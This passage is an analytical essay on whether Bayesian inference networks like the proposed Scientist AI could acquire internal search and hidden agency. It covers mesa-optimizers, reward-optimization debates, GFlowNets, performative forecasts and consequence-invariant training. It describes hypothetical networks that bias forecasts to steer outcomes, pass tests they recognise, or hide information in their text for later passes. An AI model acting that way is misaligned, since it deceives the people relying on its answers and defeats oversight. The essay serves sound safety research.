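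A network trained to predict probabilities can also learn to search internally. Predicting a strong chess player's moves is difficult because chess is difficult, but a simple rule predicts a beginner who captures whenever possible. Training on a question about an agent should therefore encourage internal planning only when the agent's plans affect the answer and simpler patterns don't predict those plans.

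Research on predicting agents is at an earlier stage. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences produced by pairs of simple automata that react to each other's outputs. The network kept a separate belief about each automaton, and linear probes recovered both beliefs almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced the belief about one automaton with a belief from another sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98 percent of the way to what the new belief implied. The predictions were harder to steer for some other pairs.

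If each automaton has three states and three possible outputs, a joint belief needs up to 26 dimensions, while separate beliefs need at most 10. The automata follow fixed probabilistic rules and don't plan, so the network can predict them by updating its beliefs. The researchers also prove that any sequence of paired outputs could come from two interacting automata, so finding two separate beliefs inside a network doesn't show that it is modeling two real agents.

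### What researchers have not examined

Scientist AI would need a large inference network that answers open-ended questions, and nobody has published a study of internal search in one. The best-understood networks have a few million parameters at most, and their problems involve three hidden states, a simple cipher or five logical variables. TabPFN is much larger, but researchers have mainly tested it on ordinary tables, where there may be little reason to search. Large language models answer open-ended questions, but they don't learn from cases with a known prior and likelihood, and most of the prominent ones have also been fine-tuned.

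Researchers could narrow this gap by training an inference network on simulated cases whose difficulty they control. Some cases would require only counting or averaging, while others would contain a logic puzzle with a known solution. Researchers could then use activation patching to test whether the network represents possible solutions before it outputs a probability, and whether it does so only on the hard cases. A second set of cases could involve agents that plan different numbers of steps ahead, to test whether the network looks further ahead when the agents do.

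## Is choosing good actions itself a form of Bayesian inference?

So far, the main reason to treat the two kinds of training differently has been that a game network learns which move is best, while an inference network learns what is probably true. A well-known mathematical conversion blurs that distinction. If we treat success as evidence, Bayes' rule assigns a probability to every action, with the highest probabilities going to the best actions. The conversion also works in reverse, and researchers use it to train networks with rewards to sample from posteriors.

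### Turning a reward into a likelihood

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives a standard derivation. An agent passes through a series of states s, takes an action a in each, and collects a reward r(s, a). The derivation adds an artificial yes-or-no variable O to every step, which equals 1 if the step was "optimal", with the probability

p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a) / α)

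The number α is the temperature. (A probability can't exceed 1, so rewards must be zero or negative, but subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them fixes this without changing the result.) Now suppose that O was 1 at every step, and ask what the agent did. If chance plays no part and all actions were equally probable beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

p(sequence of actions | O = 1 throughout) ∝ exp(total reward / α)

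The sequence with the highest total reward is therefore the most probable, and the probability of any other sequence falls exponentially with the difference between its total reward and the highest.

In the toy tree, the two moves were worth 0.2 and 0.4 to the player. With equal priors and a temperature of 0.1, their likelihoods are proportional to exp(2) ≈ 7.4 and exp(4) ≈ 54.6. The posterior on the better move is 54.6 / (7.4 + 54.6), or about 0.88. At a temperature of 0.05, it is about 0.98. As the temperature approaches zero, the posterior approaches 1, which gives the ordinary rule of always choosing the best move.

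For longer sequences, the calculation works backward from the last step, much as a planner would. It finds the probability that everything from a given state onward is optimal, and the logarithm of that probability plays the part of the state's value:

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. The formula is a soft maximum. For the two moves it gives 0.413, just above the larger value of 0.4, which it approaches as the temperature falls.

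Levine traces the idea that choosing good actions is a form of inference to Rudolf Kalman, who described in 1960 how an algorithm for estimating a system's state could also solve certain control problems. In 2003 Hagai Attias proposed planning with a method like those used to fit hidden Markov models. Brian Ziebart later used the same connection to infer an agent's rewards from its behavior.

The exponential is only one way to define success, and other definitions give other posteriors. If 0.2 and 0.4 are chances of winning, conditioning on a single win gives the better move a posterior of only 0.67. Conditioning on three wins in a row with the same move gives 0.89. Lowering the temperature is like requiring more wins in a row.

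### Luck and opponents

When results depend on chance, conditioning on success produces bad decisions. Suppose one action is worth 0.4 for certain, and another has a 10 percent chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing. The gamble is worth only 0.1 on average, but at a temperature of 0.1 it receives 97.6 percent of the posterior, because the most likely explanation for the agent's success is that it gambled and got lucky. Levine describes this as an agent assuming that it has some influence over chance events.

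He fixes this by holding the probabilities of chance events at their true values and letting only the agent's choices change. The gamble's share then falls to 4.7 percent. This version is still variational inference, but it no longer simply conditions on success.

An opponent causes a similar problem. Suppose the player in the toy tree conditions on a win and treats the opponent's reply as a coin flip. The posterior for A is then 0.55, the same as when the leaves stood for strains of a disease. But A is the worse move, and to favor B the player has to assume that the opponent also chooses replies for their effects. The worked case started from 0.2 and 0.4, the values after the opponent's best replies, so it skipped this step. Rewriting the problem as inference doesn't remove the need to find those replies.

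An agent may also not know how its environment behaves. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) reviews K-learning, a modification of the framework meant to deal with this uncertainty.

### How close AlphaZero comes

AlphaZero's visit counts, as noted earlier, approximate a trade-off between high values and staying near the policy network's probabilities P. The posterior in the worked case solves a very similar problem, but with the KL divergence the other way round. If y is the distribution over moves and λ sets the strength of the penalty, the two problems and their solutions are:

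| | Quantity to maximize | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ KL(P ‖ y) | y(a) = λ P(a) / (u − Q(a)) |
| Posterior given success | Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ KL(y ‖ P) | y(a) ∝ P(a) exp(Q(a) / λ) |

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* points out this reversal and how it changes the solution. When λ is 0.1, which corresponds to about 100 simulations if the exploration constant is 1, the visit-count formula gives the better move 0.81, while the exponential form gives it 0.88. With 800 simulations, the visit-count formula gives the 0.92 found earlier, and the exponential form gives 0.997. The results differ because KL(P ‖ y) grows without limit as y approaches zero for any move to which the network assigns nonzero probability. A weak move therefore keeps a share roughly proportional to λ, whereas in the exponential form its share quickly becomes negligible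 as λ falls.

The formula also breaks a basic property of Bayes' rule, that the odds between two hypotheses depend only on their own priors and likelihoods. If we add a third move worth 0.4, with the same prior as the others and λ still at 0.1, the posterior odds between the original two moves stay at 7.4 to 1. But the odds from the visit-count formula drop from 4.2 to 3.6, a change that no fixed likelihood for each move can reproduce.

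So AlphaZero's targets aren't literally posteriors, though both solutions concentrate on the best move as λ shrinks. The researchers also trained a network toward the exact solution of the visit-count problem, and used that solution to search and act. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, their program learned faster and scored higher than the standard method when each search had only five simulations. With 50, the two were fairly close. The direction of a KL term is a weak basis for a safety argument, especially since designers can change it.

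### Posteriors learned from a reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object step by step, for example a molecule from fragments. It learns to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a positive number called its reward. Yoshua Bengio, first author of the Scientist AI proposal, co-wrote the 2021 paper that introduced these networks.

*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022) uses one to infer which variables in a dataset influence which others. The network draws a graph G, and its reward is the prior multiplied by the likelihood of the data D:

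R(G) = P(G) · P(D | G)

The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so a network that uses this product as its reward and samples graphs in proportion to reward is sampling from the posterior. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) applies the same method to a model's parameters. According to the paper, training also yields an estimate of the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule, which is usually the hard part to compute.

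In the medical example, the reward for "ill" after a positive test is 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009, and for "healthy" it is 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. A GFlowNet would learn to answer "ill" 15.4 percent of the time, while a system that maximized the same reward would always answer "healthy". So we can't conclude that a network is learning to maximize anything just because its training uses a "reward".

Even so, the training is closely related to reinforcement learning. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) proves that a GFlowNet's policy is also the best policy for a particular reinforcement learning problem. The agent in that problem receives log R for the finished object, plus a bonus, with a weight of exactly 1, for keeping its choices random (the entropy of its policy). The reward also needs small adjustments along the way, because a network can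 often build the same object in several orders. It could add the arrows of a three-arrow graph in six orders, and without the adjustments it would draw that graph six times too often compared with a one-arrow graph. Earlier work had concluded that the equivalence failed whenever an object could be built in more than one way.

Tiapkin and colleagues applied this result by using an existing reinforcement learning algorithm to train GFlowNets. On a molecule-building task with about 10¹⁶ possible states, the algorithm found more of the separate groups of high-reward molecules than the standard GFlowNet methods did.

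*Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) notes that this kind of link involves the entropy bonus, so the objective differs from that of standard reinforcement learning. That is true, but the two objectives lie on a single scale. With suitable adjustments, changing the weight on the bonus from 1 to λ makes the network sample in proportion to R raised to the power 1/λ. At a weight of 0.5, the network in the medical example answers "ill" 3.2 percent of the time, and at 0.1 it almost never does. As λ falls, the sampler turns into a maximizer, and Bayes' rule holds only when λ is 1. Designers move along this scale deliberately. In the molecule experiments, the researchers raised the original score to powers between 4 and 16 to concentrate the samples on the best candidates.

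### Why a sampler has to explore

The inference networks described earlier learn from patient cases drawn by a simulation program, whereas a GFlowNet usually learns from objects it builds itself. Training can correct the GFlowNet's probabilities only for objects it has tried, so it can't give more weight to a good explanation that the GFlowNet never generates.

Good explanations may also lie far apart, with only poor ones in between. Tiapkin and colleagues tested their method on grids where the reward is high near the corners and very low across wide areas between them. A network that has found one corner gets little reward for moving toward another. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which the network mostly visits the regions it found first, so training improves it there and makes it return more often. *Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) adds that the average loss can look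 as if training has finished while the network is badly wrong about regions it hasn't discovered. If reaching one of those regions takes three steps, each with a 1 percent probability, the network will get there on average once in a million attempts.

The direction of the KL divergence matters here too. Levine contrasts supervised learning, which minimizes KL(target ‖ network), with reinforcement learning, which minimizes KL(network ‖ target). Suppose the target has peaks at −1 and +1, but the network can represent only one peak. Supervised learning puts it at 0, the lowest-reward point between them. Reinforcement learning puts it on one of the real peaks and misses the other. A GFlowNet trained on its own samples behaves like reinforcement learning in this respect, so when the target is a posterior, it can miss an entire explanation.

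Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026), in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, point out that a network that generates its own examples can lower its average loss either by correcting its errors or merely by avoiding the objects it gets wrong. The full gradient of the loss contains a term for each. Standard training drops the avoidance term by treating the choice of examples as fixed. The researchers instead reverse it, so that the network generates more of the objects it gets wrong, but only those to which it gives too little probability. Without that restriction, objects that already had too much probability would gain more.

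*Avoid What You Know* (2026) uses a second network to look for high-reward objects that the first network samples too rarely. Tiapkin and colleagues suggest extending AlphaZero's kind of tree search to GFlowNets, although they didn't try it. A network trained that way would distill a search and learn a posterior at the same time, so we can't tell the two settings apart by training method alone.

### Goals written as priors

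Active inference, a theory from neurobiology, goes further and describes all of an agent's behavior as inference. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent in a simple maze, where it can go left, go right or consult a cue, and may find cheese or get a shock. Its goals are prior preferences rather than a reward function, so a preference for cheese is a high prior probability of observing cheese. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which is low when the plan is expected to lead to preferred observations and reduce uncertainty. The agent may therefore consult the cue first.

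This is a clear case of posterior computation producing action. But the agent's preference for cheese, which acts as a prior, can guide its actions only if ordinary evidence doesn't correct it. In the medical example, the prior of 1 percent is a claim about patients, and a doctor who found that 2 percent were ill should change it. If the agent in the maze revised its preference in the same way, it would come to "prefer" shocks after receiving enough of them.

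Wilson and colleagues keep the philosophical distinction between beliefs, which should fit the world, and desires, which aim to make the world fit them. They note that some theorists want to merge the two into a single class of expectations. They also argue that, as such agents explore more, effective control over them has to work increasingly through their prior preferences.

### Conditioning on evidence and conditioning on success

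Choosing an action differs from inferring a fact in what the variables stand for, not in the equations. After a medical test, the network conditions on a result that already exists, and its output can't change that result. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) likewise notes that the reward for a graph depends on a fixed dataset. In control as inference, the condition is a success that hasn't happened yet, and acting on the posterior helps bring it about.

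We can check the posterior for illness by counting patients. If the model is right, about 15.4 percent of many patients with positive tests will be ill. We can't check the 0.88 for the better move in the toy tree this way, because it depends on a temperature somebody chose.

However, users can give an inference network either kind of condition. Suppose someone shows it a chess position and asks for White's next move, given that White wins. The answer is a guess about history if the game took place in 1950, but it is advice if the game is still in progress and the person asking is playing White. The network's inputs and outputs can be identical in both cases.

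Language models can already answer questions of this form. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) trains a model with a GFlowNet objective to fill in the middle of a text, given its beginning and end. If the beginning describes the present situation and the end describes a goal someone has reached, the middle describes how they got there, and a reader could try to follow the same steps.

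The action a predictor infers from a success might not be a good plan, because the inference mixes what works with what agents usually do. Suppose that nine times out of ten, players choose a move that wins with probability 0.2, and the other time they choose one that wins with probability 0.4. Given one win, the posterior on the better move is 18 percent. Given ten wins in a row with the same move, it is 99 percent, so asking about an extreme success can push a predictor's answer far from ordinary behavior. Hidden causes can also make the answer misleading. If surgeons operate only on the sickest patients, recovery may count as evidence against surgery even where surgery helps, unless the network's input includes how sick each patient was.

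A network can infer what White played, given that White won, without preferring that White win. If asked what White played given that White failed to win, the same network would shift its probability toward the weaker move. The user supplies the goal in the question, though the network still has to work out where the moves lead. Withholding the power to act from a system like Scientist AI wouldn't prevent people from using it to choose actions. A user could ask which experiments a team had run, given that it cured a disease within a year, and then run them.

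## When does internal search amount to hidden agency?

An inference network could search through thousands of theories before it answers a question, without its answer depending on what anyone will do with it, while another network could run the same search and then adjust its answer to bring about some outcome. Writers on AI safety have drawn several distinctions that might separate these cases. These distinctions can be tested on Leela's policy network, which looks ahead in chess, and on an inference network that searches over hypotheses. NeuroSAT comes close to being such an inference network, and a large version of Scientist AI might be one.

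### Optimizers inside networks

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the usual term for this worry, "mesa-optimizer", in their 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer. Their main concern was that its objective might differ from the one used in training. The two could agree on every training example but differ on later inputs.

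Leela's network only partly meets this definition. Cruz's experiments suggest that it represents two lines of play at once, but nobody has found an objective inside it that scores them. Its value output estimates the chance of winning, but no experiment has shown that the network uses such an estimate to choose between moves.

The small transformer that Palumbo and colleagues studied comes closer, since it checks all 32 possible assignments, and its only criterion is whether they satisfy a logic formula. A larger inference network that scored theories by their prior and their fit to the data would also count as a mesa-optimizer, but it wouldn't have hidden agency, because its score wouldn't depend on what happens after it answers.

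In a post for Conjecture, Beren Millidge distinguishes between direct and amortized optimizers. With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer such as MCTS would find the best solution, while an amortized one, which applies a learned mapping, would find the exact posterior over solutions given its training data. He gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to align AI. No such book exists on the internet, so a perfect model of internet text would produce what people today might guess the book contains.

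Millidge describes a mesa-optimizer as a direct optimizer that forms inside an amortized one, which can happen because solving a problem is sometimes the best way to predict its answer. He tentatively expected this to be difficult for networks with a fixed number of layers and no recurrence. Later evidence fits his view fairly well, because the signs of competing plans are clearer in the recurrent Sokoban network than in Leela. He also warned that an optimizer could form across several passes if a model encoded hidden information in its text for later passes to use. That would be a concern for any system that writes explanations before answering, as Scientist AI might.

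But direct optimization is a way of getting an answer, and a network could use it purely to be accurate.

### Mesa-induction

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, has suggested distinguishing internal search by its purpose. In an online discussion, another researcher had written that language models already acquire a mesa-optimizer from prediction alone, one that draws inferences from the text in front of it. Demski preferred the term mesa-induction, meaning that a trained network contains a learned process for drawing conclusions from evidence. He didn't find the experiments on planning ahead convincing as evidence of agency, because planning can be purely epistemic, serving only to work out what is true or what comes next. The other researcher accepted the term, adding that induction is a restricted type of optimization and that the original remark wasn't meant to imply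 agency, so their disagreement was mostly about terminology.

An inference network that searches over hypotheses fits Demski's term well. Leela's look-ahead may fit it too, since Leela was trained to predict which moves a search program would favor, and following the line after a knight sacrifice is a good way to do that. But the term doesn't come with a test. A network might use the same representation of the future to predict an outcome or to bring it about, so finding the representation doesn't show which of these the network is doing.

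### The three pillars of agency

Fornasiere and colleagues define agency by three properties, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. For example, a scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three, and removing any one of them should reduce the risk substantially. Internal search by itself adds to intelligence but not to affordances or goal-directedness.

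The test for goal-directedness is strict. Under it, an ordinary classifier has no goal, but one that gives double weight to one class has a preference. In the medical example, doubling the weight on ill patients would raise the best output after a positive test from 15.4 to 26.7 percent. This preference biases the output, but it is not yet hidden agency, because the network would output 26.7 percent even if no doctor ever read the result.

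Leela's policy network is an awkward case for this scheme. A chess engine counts as goal-directed, yet the policy network learned with the same kind of loss as the classifier that passes the test. Adding a few lines of code to play its highest-rated move turns it into a player that wins games. Fornasiere and colleagues accept something similar for language models, which have no goals as predictors of their training text but can easily acquire goals from the surrounding software or from further training.

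The inference network would score high on intelligence and, if training works as intended, low on goal-directedness. It has few affordances, since it can only output a probability, but people may act on that probability.

### Does AlphaZero optimize for its reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner disputes the common assumption that training a system with rewards gives it the goal of getting reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. In 2023, he added a note limiting the post to model-free policy-gradient methods, which use reward only to adjust the network's weights. The Sokoban agents learned this way.

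AlphaZero is a harder case because it plans. The LessWrong question *When is reward ever the optimization target* names the writer Gwern as Turner's opponent on this point, and the two argued about AlphaZero in the comments on Turner's later post, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). Gwern accused Turner of treating AlphaZero as an annoying exception, as if advanced AI would never plan or search. Turner replied that AlphaZero doesn't optimize for reward either. He said its network learns to evaluate positions and the search relies on those evaluations, so the combined system may be pursuing something that only correlated with reward during training, such as capturing pieces. He would agree with Gwern if most of the program's optimization came from searching on the reward itself.

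Gwern answered that search corrects such mistakes. With enough simulations, it reaches the ends of games, where the rules determine the winner and the network's misjudgments no longer matter. On this view, the network is a cache that reduces the work of searching without changing the search's target. Gwern also pointed to Go programs with MCTS that give up territory when they are ahead to make the win safer, since they are rewarded for winning regardless of the margin.

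Gwern is right about the limit, but no chess program gets near it. With 800 simulations, most lines stop at positions that the network has to evaluate. A bad evaluation can keep the search away from a winning move, as it did in some of Leela's failed puzzles, and this is the kind of dependence Turner had in mind. His own condition is hard to apply because much of AlphaZero's strength is already in its network, which learned it from earlier searches. The Go example shows that these programs pursue wins over territory, but not that they pursue reward over wins, because reward and winning always coincide in Go. A program that could set its own score to +1 without winning would let us test this, but AlphaZero can't do that.

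Millidge took a middle position in a comment on the same post. He agreed with Turner about model-free methods but described AlphaGo-style programs as having a part that directly maximizes reward, guided by learned rules of thumb. He expects AI systems to become more like this and thinks most of the danger comes from that change rather than from scaling up pure generative models.

The look-ahead studies examined the policy network without its search, so this dispute doesn't settle what they found. Seth Herd's answer to the LessWrong question offers a scale that can be applied to that network. A system at the lowest of his three levels has habits trained by reward. A system at the middle level predicts the outcomes of its actions and selects the actions that serve a goal, and one at the highest level picks a future state and plans how to reach it. Leela's policy network has many habits and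 some signs of the middle level. An inference network answering a factual question isn't choosing among actions unless it treats its possible answers as actions and predicts what each would cause.

### A forecast that could start a bank run

Banks lend out most of the money that people deposit, so even a sound bank can fail if too many depositors want their money back at once. Suppose a news site publishes a network's estimate of the probability that a particular bank will suffer a run this week. Depositors ignore any figure below 20 percent, and the probability of a run is then 5 percent. If the figure is 20 percent or higher, many of them withdraw their money, and the probability jumps to 98 percent. (All these numbers are invented.)

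Two forecasts would be accurate, because the probability is 5 percent if the site publishes 5 percent and 98 percent if it publishes 98 percent. Fornasiere and colleagues discuss this problem as performative prediction, in which a forecast changes what it forecasts.

A network might search through many explanations of past bank runs before it answers, whether it uses the results to find the most accurate answer or to choose an answer for its effects. If it searches only for the most accurate answer, its output depends on the question. It outputs 5 percent when asked for the chance of a run if nobody sees a forecast, and 98 percent when asked for the chance if the site publishes a forecast of 30 percent. The second answer has to account for how depositors react, but the published figure is fixed by the question. If the network instead chooses its answer for its effects, it picks the published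 figure itself, and its output depends on the outcome it is trying to bring about.

| What determines the output | Output |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, if nobody sees the forecast | 5 percent |
| Accuracy, if the site publishes 30 percent | 98 percent |
| Preventing a run | Any figure below 20 percent |
| Causing a run | Any figure of 20 percent or more |
| Having the lowest average loss after publication | 98 percent |

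The last row is the most troubling because the goal sounds harmless. Under the log loss used earlier, a correct forecast of 5 percent has an average loss of 0.199, while a correct forecast of 98 percent has an average loss of 0.098 because the outcome is closer to certain. A network that chose its forecasts to be as accurate as possible after publication would therefore forecast 98 percent, which would start the run and make the forecast correct.

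Researchers often can't tell from one forecast which kind of network produced it, since a network trying to prevent a run could also output 5 percent. The difference would be visible with a weaker bank, whose probability of a run is 30 percent as long as depositors stay calm. Asked about that case, an accurate network outputs 30 percent regardless of who will read the answer. A network that protects the bank might output 30 percent when it expects the answer to stay in an archive and 19 percent when it expects the news site to print it. Researchers could test for this by changing only what the network is told about its readers, although a network that recognized the test could still pass it.

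Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking only questions that fix the network's output in advance, such as how probable a run would be if the network answered 30 percent. They say that ensuring accurate answers is an open problem. When several forecasts would each come true, they suggest choosing among them without regard to the consequences, for example by picking the one that is least definite about the future.

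If that means the less certain forecast, the rule picks 5 percent here. But if an alarming forecast raised the probability of a run only to 80 percent, the rule would pick 80 percent, and publishing it would start the run. This wouldn't be hidden agency, because the network wouldn't have chosen the forecast for its effects, but the bank could fail anyway. Someone outside the network would still have to decide whether to publish.

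### What chess look-ahead says about steering

In chess, the network's possible outputs are actions. To rate the knight sacrifice on g6, Leela has to compute what follows from it, because its training targets depend on those consequences. So the network favors moves for their effects on the board. One could call this agency within the game, but it isn't hidden, since finding moves with good effects is the task.

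Leela would have hidden agency if it chose moves for effects that the task doesn't call for. For instance, it might play a weak move because its developers respond to losses with more training. The look-ahead studies give no reason to suspect this. The network's input describes a chessboard and contains nothing about developers, and its training targets were recorded before it produced any output. But a network trained on text would learn about depositors, news sites and the people who read its forecasts, so it would have the knowledge needed to predict the effects of its answers. Leela lacks that knowledge, so evidence about Leela offers little reassurance about such a network.

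The winning sacrifices that Leela finds and then discards for safer moves are more relevant, because they suggest that training can leave a network with a preference that nobody specified. Even so, the preference seems to be for a style of play. In the bank example, it would resemble a habit of giving low figures, even in private forecasts. Such a habit could do a lot of damage, but the network wouldn't be adjusting its figures to get a particular result from depositors.

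### Choosing what to think about

One objection is that no sharp line separates search from agency, because working out a hard answer already requires decisions. Demski grants that good reasoning involves agency in principle, especially when time is limited. In the earlier example of factoring 8,633, a network that tries each prime in order, starting from 2, needs 24 attempts to reach 89. If it knows that the two factors are of similar size, it can start just below the square root, about 92.9, and find 89 at the first attempt. It would then be choosing a step for its effect, which is to get the answer sooner. For a network searching among billions of scientific theories, the choice of what to examine next could determine whether it finds a good one at all.

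The usual reply is that this goal need not extend beyond the computation. The network chooses among its own internal steps, which affect its later activations, and it succeeds if it correctly answers a question someone else posed. Trying 89 before 2 doesn't require any preference about the outside world. In the bank example, a network might examine how depositors behaved in past panics before it looks at interest rates, because that is more informative. This choice directs the network's computation and has no effect on the depositors.

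The reply holds as long as the network's options stay internal. The Sokoban agents that walked in circles, apparently to gain time for planning, used actions in their environment to help a computation. An inference system could do the same if it were able to request new data, rent more computers or ask its users to wait. Even if it took these actions only to answer the question better, they would still affect the world.

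Scientist AI's design is meant to rule out these options. When two theories fit all past observations equally well, Fornasiere and colleagues want the system to average over them rather than seek an experiment that would decide between them. In their design, the generator directs attention and need not be neutral, and the estimator evaluates what the generator produces. They also expect any goals to be harder to hide because the system must state its causal reasoning in readable form.

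This division of labor protects better against bad arguments than against omitted ones. If the generator's output never includes the possibility that depositors will read the forecast, a neutral estimator may rate publishing the 30 percent forecast as safe.

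## Does training on fixed data remove the pressure to steer outcomes?

In self-play, a network's own moves affect what it learns next. Suppose AlphaZero's policy output begins to favor an aggressive opening for White. The program then plays that opening more often, so more of its later training positions come from those games. If White tends to win them, the value output for White rises in those positions, later searches visit them more, and the policy output favors the opening even more.

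In this loop, the network's outputs change its later training data, and the search and game results favor moves that lead to wins. If they didn't favor winning moves, the data might drift toward whatever the network already played, but nothing would train the network to steer games toward a particular result.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) describes a training process for Scientist AI that depends only on a fixed dataset and a prior. The paper calls the resulting predictor disinterested because the effects of its predictions do not influence its training.

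A fixed dataset doesn't prevent look-ahead. The Leela network learned from stored searches that its own moves never influenced, and it still came to represent later moves. A network trained to imitate an agent's recorded choices can also pick up the agent's habits. Bengio and colleagues try to avoid this by rewriting the data, which they call contextualization. A sentence from a website becomes a record that a certain author wrote it on a certain date. Only direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs count as plain facts. The network then has to explain why the author wrote the sentence, and one possible explanation is that the sentence is true.

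A chess record would likewise show that White played a knight to g6 in a certain game. The network would treat the move as an event to explain, although explaining it might still require following the line to the checkmate on h4.

### Consequence-invariant training

The consequence invariance rule covers the loss, the method of updating the weights and the choice of checkpoint (a saved version of the network). None of them may favor a network for the real or predicted consequences of people using its answers. In the recorded talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) explained why the rule includes predicted consequences. A network that models the world could infer that biased predictions would reduce its future errors, for example by influencing engineers to give it more computing power.

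The rule still allows questions about consequences, such as how depositors would react to a published forecast. It also allows training to correct the network for misjudging their reaction, but it forbids favoring a network because its answers prevent a bank run.

Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. If we swap futures that are equally likely under the prior and leave the past unchanged, training must treat a network and its swapped counterpart the same way. A loss that favored networks for bringing about one of those futures would break this symmetry, because after the swap it would have to favor different networks.

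In one example, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the network's forecast influences the move. If the network gives "up" any probability between 25 and 75 percent, that becomes the true probability. The network could therefore steer the number toward a target while still forecasting accurately. To steer toward 3, it would forecast a 75 percent chance of "up" whenever the number is below 3 and a 25 percent chance whenever it is above.

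The symmetry rules out steering toward 3. Swapping up and down turns 1 into −1, so a network that respects the symmetry and forecasts 75 percent at 1 must forecast 25 percent at −1, which pushes the number away from 3. But the swap leaves 0 unchanged, so the network could still steer toward 0 by forecasting 25 percent at 1 and 75 percent at −1.

The exact posterior always respects the symmetry. A partly trained network usually doesn't, because its errors are lopsided, so the researchers require the symmetry only of the training process. This requirement gives no protection where the past already determines the future, and it is hard to verify from a network's answers. It is also unclear exactly how the requirement relates to the plain-language rule.

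### A bound on dangerous predictors

Even without a reward for steering, training might produce a dangerous network by accident. The paper's main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of this. The theorem assumes a guardrail that withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log odds of a specified harmful event by at least a set amount.

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail, instead of a system that withholds every answer, raises the log odds of that event over the whole period of use by more than the designers allow. The definition uses the exact posterior to calculate the increase, so a hazard that the posterior misses doesn't count.

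The proof sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss, so that those in the same band are about equally far from the posterior. Before training, when the weights are random, some share of the predictors in each band is dangerous. The largest of these shares is R_shell. Training may then raise the share within a band, and C_bad is a limit on the factor by which it does so in any band at any step. The dangerous share of every band is therefore at most C_bad times R_shell, and so is the share across all bands together:

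P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Suppose, hypothetically, that three bands have dangerous shares of 1, 2 and 4 in a million before training. R_shell is then 4 in a million. If training raises no share more than tenfold, C_bad is 10, and the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most 40 in a million. This bound holds however training moves networks between the bands, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. If C_bad were 250,000, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing.

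Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is simple algebra once its main assumption is in place. The assumption is only that C_bad is finite, so the safety case depends on how large C_bad and R_shell are, and neither can be computed directly in practice. They argue that R_shell should be small but say that nobody has formally established this for specific scenarios.

In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, before the paper came out, Bengio spoke of a guarantee that the probability of the AI doing something bad of its own accord is "vanishingly small". The announcement of the paper, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), more cautiously describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

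An appendix offers a weaker result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. As computing power grows, the predictor approaches the exact posterior, and the system becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. This result still assumes that the guardrail is adequate over the whole period of use, and small increases in risk can add up. If 100 answers each raise the log odds of harm by 0.05, and these increases accumulate, the probability of harm grows from 0.01 percent to about 1.5 percent.

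### Ten thousand coordinated errors

The argument that R_shell is small starts from the idea that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a mental-health chatbot whose replies pass through the predictor's guardrail. To cause severe harm to 100 initially healthy users, the predictor might have to approve a harmful reply at 100 critical points in each user's conversations, or 10,000 errors in all. If 1 percent of the predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

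They add that the 1 percent is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. R_shell is the actual share of predictors that produce the whole pattern, however the errors are related.

In his talk, Bengio made a similar calculation for Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves, choosing at random has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of producing a winning strategy. He proposes measuring agency by the logarithm of such a number, about 664 bits here. He argues that predictors with that much agency are so rare that training is very unlikely to produce one by chance.

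AlphaZero shows that the rarity of dangerous predictors among random networks isn't enough to keep training from finding them. Its winning strategies were similarly rare, but training found them because the search and the game results guided it toward them. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks. The chance of guessing the answers to 10,000 evenly balanced yes-or-no questions is about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, yet a network can learn to fit that many answers. The loss bands are meant to address this by comparing dangerous predictors only with others that are equally accurate. C_bad then has to account for anything else in training that favors the dangerous ones, so the argument depends heavily on training not rewarding steering.

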